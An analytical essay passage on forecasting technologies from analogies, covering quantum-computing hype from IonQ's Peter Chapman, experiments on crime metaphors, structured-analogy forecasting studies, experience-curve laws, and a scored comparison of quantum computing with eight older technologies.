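Brown and Michael studied this in medicine, through plans to transplant animal organs into people. In the early 1990s, genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to stop the human immune system from rejecting pig organs, and a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. One researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everyone would automatically get a pig heart at fifty. Ten years later, the people who had shared these hopes found them naive. (Surgeons first put a genetically modified pig heart into a living patient in 2022.)

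Some of the same people then gave their views on stem cells, by then the exciting new field. A kidney surgeon who admitted that he had misjudged pig organs expected stem cells to progress quickly because he thought that putting a pig kidney into a person went "against basic biology" and that stem cells didn't. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls", partly because scientists looking for money are under pressure to exaggerate. Both men remembered the same disappointment, but they disagreed about whether stem cells were similar enough to pig organs to repeat it.

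Brown and Michael point out that the researcher's warning also has practical effects, because it makes it harder for stem cell scientists to win support. The same is true of warnings from people who doubt quantum computing. The commenter Rahul compared quantum computing to fusion power and flying cars, which helps a sceptic's case as much as a comparison to the Wright brothers helps a company's.

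Brown and Michael also use an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie to explain who believes the promises. Scientists who do the experiments know how often they go wrong, so they tend to be unsure of the results. People who only use the results are more confident, while people committed to a rival approach are also doubtful. A scientist who starts a company can be cautious in the laboratory and confident in front of investors. The founders may gain from a rise in the share price long before anyone knows whether the technology works, and if it fails, investors and patients bear much of the harm. Brown and Michael quote only a few of the interviews, all from one field, so the quotations illustrate this pattern but don't show how common it is.

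Founders need money whether or not their machine will eventually work, so companies that go on to fail will make confident comparisons with the Wright brothers, as will companies that go on to succeed. Such a comparison is therefore almost no evidence of whether a company will succeed.

### Peter Chapman's comparisons

In November 2019, soon after Google's quantum supremacy announcement, Peter Chapman gave an interview for the PYMNTS article *Quantum Computing's Wright Brothers' Moment*. Chapman was chief executive of IonQ, an American company that builds quantum computers from electrically charged atoms. IonQ and Microsoft had just announced that customers would be able to use IonQ's machines over the internet. Chapman had good reason to praise Google's result, even though Google was a competitor, because IonQ needed programmers to write software for its machines. He said the result signalled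 to programmers everywhere that quantum computing was coming.

Google's chief executive had made the same comparison a few weeks earlier. The PYMNTS article uses it to explain why a brief, useless demonstration could matter. The comparison also suggests a pace, because the article adds that the first commercial flight followed seven years later. (That fits a 1910 flight that carried a load of silk across Ohio. Scheduled passenger flights began only in 1914.) Yet the article also says that predicting useful quantum computers in 2019 was as hard as it would have been in 1903 to predict Concorde, which first flew 65 years later.

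Chapman made a second comparison, about uses. He said that in the 1970s people expected computers to make excellent calculators, and that today's guesses about quantum computing would look just as unimaginative in five or ten years. He may be right, but the comparison is also convenient, because it lets the lack of a known use, which ought to worry a customer, be taken as a sign that the best uses are still to come.

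His most informative statement was a forecast that anyone could check, and it didn't draw on history. He said that IonQ would have 100 qubits in 18 months, good enough for "really interesting applications" to begin. Eleven months later, according to *Startup IonQ drastically ups the quantum computing ante* (Hackett, 2020), IonQ announced a machine with 32 qubits and called it the most powerful in the world. It based this claim on an "expected" quantum volume of more than 4 million. The record, which Honeywell had announced the day before, was 128.

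Quantum volume is 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the largest square circuit (*n* qubits and *n* rounds of operations) that a machine runs reliably enough. Honeywell's 128 is 2⁷ and 4 million is about 2²², so the large gap between the two figures reflects a difference between 7 qubits and 22. IonQ's figure was also an expectation, not a measurement. The company did not reach 100 qubits by May 2021, when the 18 months ended.

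Chapman later chose a different comparison. The introduction to *Peter Chapman*, an interview on the website of SoftBank Vision Fund, an investor in IonQ, gives his view that quantum computing is nearing its "ChatGPT moment". A company that wants money soon has good reason to prefer this comparison, since ChatGPT reached a mass market within weeks and the aeroplane took decades. But ChatGPT was a new way to use a technology that already worked, on computers people already owned, and quantum computing has nothing similar ready for release.

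In the meantime, IonQ won contracts and raised money. Commercial quantum advantage was still one of its targets in November 2023, according to Baker (2023), in *IonQ Hits $100M in Revenue, Targets Quantum Advantage*. The $100 million in that headline was not revenue but cumulative bookings, the total value of contracts customers had signed so far. In March 2025, after Chapman had stepped down as chief executive, IonQ raised $360 million by selling new shares on the stock market, according to a headline in The Quantum Insider's *Peter Chapman*. These figures don't show how much of the money the comparisons brought in, because customers and investors could also consider the machines themselves.

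Chapman has since left IonQ's board, and TechSpot reports that he now expects a major breakthrough in less than three years. He imagines people waking up one morning to learn that a quantum computer has helped cure cancer. Maryland's governor, the kind of ally van Lente had in mind, has backed a plan to make the area around IonQ's headquarters a "Capital of Quantum", according to the same article.

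A financial motive can't be the whole explanation, because people without an obvious one make the same comparisons. Aaronson, who often criticises quantum companies' publicity, chose the Wright brothers' flight for his *New York Times* article to explain why a calculation with no practical use could matter. Chapman cited the same flight in an interview but, unlike Aaronson, used it to suggest that products would follow. A speaker's motive is a reason to examine the conclusion more closely, but knowing the motive isn't enough to judge the conclusion.

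### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on whether comparisons persuade people are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and lurking in every neighbourhood. The other half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The statistics were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do about crime.

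Of the students who read about a beast, 74% mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences. Of those who read about a virus, 56% did, and the rest favoured reforms such as better schools. When the experimenters asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% pointed to the metaphor, and most pointed to the statistics.

In a second experiment, with 253 American adults, the two versions differed by a single word, and the results were nearly the same, at 71% for "beast" and 54% for "virus". Three further experiments narrowed down the cause. In the third, people only had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a neutral report, and the two groups gave almost identical answers. In the fourth, 178 people read the metaphor in the first sentence and then chose what to investigate. Of those who read about a beast, 40% chose policing or punishment,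 compared with 22% of those who read about a virus. The fifth experiment moved the metaphor to the last sentence, and the effect disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what they read after it.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) did not find that the metaphor used for crime affected which measures people preferred. They followed up a 2013 version of the study, in which people chose from five listed measures instead of writing their own. They added a third version of the report that called crime a "problem", as well as versions without the phrases that might keep the metaphor going, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In two of their four experiments, people ranked the measures both before and after reading.

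The first three experiments, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States, had about 250 people each. That was enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but it gave less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. For the fourth, Steen and colleagues analysed answers from 1,026 Americans. Enforcement was the first choice of 53% of people who read the beast version, 55% of those who read the virus version and 56% of those who read the problem version. With groups of about 350, chance alone could move the difference between beast and virus by about seven points, but it could hardly hide a difference of 17 points. In both experiments that asked for a ranking beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they got.

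In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported that American opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, and that the metaphors still had an influence after they accounted for this. The shift matters because experimenters have to decide which policies count as enforcement. If readers come to see neighbourhood watch schemes as community work, for instance, counting them as enforcement could hide a real effect.

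Steen and colleagues had the largest sample and a proper control group, so the safest conclusion is that one word can sway some people under some conditions, probably by less than the first experiments suggested. The experiments were about crime rather than technology. Someone who compares a quantum computer to the Wright Flyer is openly making an argument, so listeners can notice the comparison and disagree with it. Participants in the experiments rarely did this when crime was described as a beast.

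Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, collected dozens of analogies for AI in a 2023 literature review. He argued that they affect which problems lawmakers notice and which rules they consider. That seems likely, since people who compare AI to electricity and people who compare it to nuclear weapons want very different things from governments. But people may also choose the analogy that fits a policy they already prefer, and a collection of analogies can't show whether the analogy or the preference came first.

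### Forecasting from several analogies

A persuasive analogy can still be a poor guide to the future. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, thought that analogies do badly partly because people use them carelessly, such as by remembering one vivid case and predicting that it will happen again. In their method, each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, rates how similar each is to the present case, and matches each past outcome to a possible outcome of the present case. An administrator then uses a fixed rule to derive the forecast from these answers, which makes it harder for experts to adjust the forecast to fit what they already believed.

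In a test of structured analogies, experts predicted what the parties to eight conflicts would decide. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, or 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with other experts didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

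The gain is encouraging but uncertain, because it comes from comparing roughly 60 forecasts made with the method to 100 made without it. If the forecasts were independent, the standard error of the 14-point difference is about 8 points, so the true gain could be very small or twice as large. The 60% figure comes from an even smaller group. Those experts may also have done better because they knew more about such conflicts, and other forecasters wouldn't gain that knowledge by listing a second analogy.

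Predicting a decision in a conflict is also quite different from predicting the arrival of a technology. The parties had a few options and chose one fairly soon, so the experts could pick their forecast from a short list. A technology can arrive in any year or not at all.

In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) studied forecasts a little more closely related to technology. They asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government programmes in a European country. One paid students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety. The questions included how many students would buy a laptop and how many weeks it would take for half of them to join. Twenty experts used only their own judgement, and another twenty listed and rated analogies before making the forecasts themselves. The second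 group was only 8.4% more accurate on average. Most of its members thought of one or two analogies for each programme, and some thought of none. Those with two or three seemed to do better.

Five other experts, who compared their analogies over a dinner and a two-hour discussion, improved on unaided judgement by 54.4%. This seems to contradict Green and Armstrong's finding that collaboration didn't help, but this result came from a single group answering five questions. Even the laptop programme concerned a product already in the shops.

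### Forecasting from a technology's own record

Forecasters can do without analogies if the technology has a long enough record of its own. Two simple rules are popular for such forecasts. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a steady percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles.

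Béla Nagy and colleagues tested these and four other rules in 2013 on the records of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available in some past year and checking it against what happened. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law "produces the best forecasts, but Moore's law is not far behind". In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one rule predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. This makes sense because production often grows by a steady percentage each year, and the two rules then predict the same thing.

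Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. In a simplified version of their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock of typical size σ. A forecaster estimates the fixed amount from *m* past years and predicts the cost τ years ahead. The typical error in the logarithm is then

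σ × √(τ + τ²/*m*).

The first term comes from shocks between now and the forecast date. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows faster because a small error in the estimated yearly change adds up every year. If σ is 0.15, a forecast ten years ahead is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8 with 20 years of data, 2.3 with five years and 3.2 with two.

The full model also lets an unexpected change in one year carry over into the next. In hindcasts on 53 technologies, it described the forecast errors well across very different products. Forecasters can therefore use it to say how far to trust a forecast, which they can't do for a comparison with the Wright brothers.

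Quantum computing has almost none of the data these rules need. Moore's law requires a series of prices for comparable products, and Wright's law also requires the number of units made. Companies have sold few quantum computers, the designs differ, and the machines do too little useful work to put a price on a unit of it. A forecaster could instead extend the trend in qubit numbers or error rates, but doubling the qubits doesn't double a machine's usefulness, and the number needed for codebreaking has fallen almost 900-fold in five years. Error correction that improves with size matters most, but it has existed on Google's kind of chip only since 2024, so *m* is about two.

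The technologies in these tests also had prices because people were already buying them, so the good results don't show how often laboratory devices go on to sell.

Language models have a longer record, about seven years, because METR's measurements go back to models from 2019. By the formula above, a forecast seven years ahead would have an error about 1.4 times as large as if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. That is tolerable, but the forecast would cover only the length of task that a model can complete, not when a hospital, for example, will reorganise its work around models.

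### Quantum computing rated against eight older technologies

Structured analogies are the obvious fallback when there is no past record to forecast from. They suit the question of when industry will first use a quantum computer routinely. Routine use here means that a company outside the quantum business relies on one every week because it does some paid work better than an ordinary computer can.

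Four features could plausibly make the wait longer. The first devices may leave a hard problem unsolved that prevents larger versions from working. An established rival may keep improving. There may be few customers for early versions. And users may need new methods, as chemists would need new quantum algorithms. In the table, 2 means that the older technology closely resembled quantum computing in that respect and 0 that it hardly did:

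| Source case | Hard problem left open | Improving rival | Few early customers | New methods needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Gas turbine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Fusion power | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Josephson computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Electronic computer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Transistor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Laser | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
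| Fission reactor | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The gas turbine, which may be the least familiar of these, burns fuel in compressed air. In early versions, the compressor used nearly all the power the turbine produced, much as error correction uses most of a quantum computer's qubits.

A rater should assign the scores before looking up how long each technology took. Anyone who already knows these histories can't do that, so a proper test would need raters who had read only a description of each technology in its first years. The scores above are rough judgements, and another rater could easily score several of them a point higher or lower.

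For the starting event, each case needs a first working device. IonQ's *The Birth of Quantum Computers* (2025) proposes 18 December 1995, when Chris Monroe and his colleagues at an American government laboratory published the first experimental quantum logic gate. Monroe later co-founded IonQ, so the company has an interest in this choice, but a first logic gate is a reasonable match for a first transistor. Adding each lag to 1995 gives these dates:

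| Source case | First device | First routine use | Lag in years | Same lag from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 1947 | Telephone equipment, 1952 | 5 | 2000 |
| Laser | 1960 | Drilling diamond dies, 1965 | 5 | 2000 |
| Electronic computer | 1945 | A bakery company's accounts, 1951 | 6 | 2001 |
| Fission reactor | 1942 | Power station, 1954 | 12 | 2007 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | about 1986 | Chip factories, 2019 | 33 | 2028 |
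| Gas turbine | 1903 | Oil refinery, about 1937 | 34 | 2029 |
| Josephson computer | about 1966 | None so far | over 60 | after 2055 |
| Fusion power | 1958 | None so far | over 68 | after 2063 |

The forecasts run from 2000 to some time after 2063. Weighting each case by its total score gives a median of 2028, the date from extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is the closest match. But almost 31 years have passed since 1995 without routine use, so the forecasts based on the four shortest lags were wrong. Among the other four cases, the two that succeeded have 13 of the 24 points, which would mean a 54% chance of routine use by 2029.

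That percentage is less precise than it looks. Lowering the score for extreme ultraviolet lithography from 7 to 5 changes it only to 50%, but leaving out fusion raises it to 72%, and someone who remembered only the technologies that succeeded would have got 100%. The choice of cases matters much more than the scores, and there is no agreed list of cases.

The choice of starting event matters even more. Counting from Google's error-correction result of December 2024 moves the weighted middle from 2028 to 2057. For a fair comparison, the older technologies would also have to start later, for example from the first gas turbine with an efficient compressor, and finding eight matching events would be hard. The forecast of 54% by 2029 seems too high, since DARPA's reviewers thought a useful machine only "more likely than not" by 2033.

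The rating exercise is more useful for deciding what to study. The two closest matches that eventually succeeded each did so after engineers solved one hard problem, the compressor in one case and a bright enough light source in the other. People who worked on those problems might be able to describe what progress looked like a few years before they were solved. The best forecasts in Green and Armstrong's study came from experts with that kind of direct experience.
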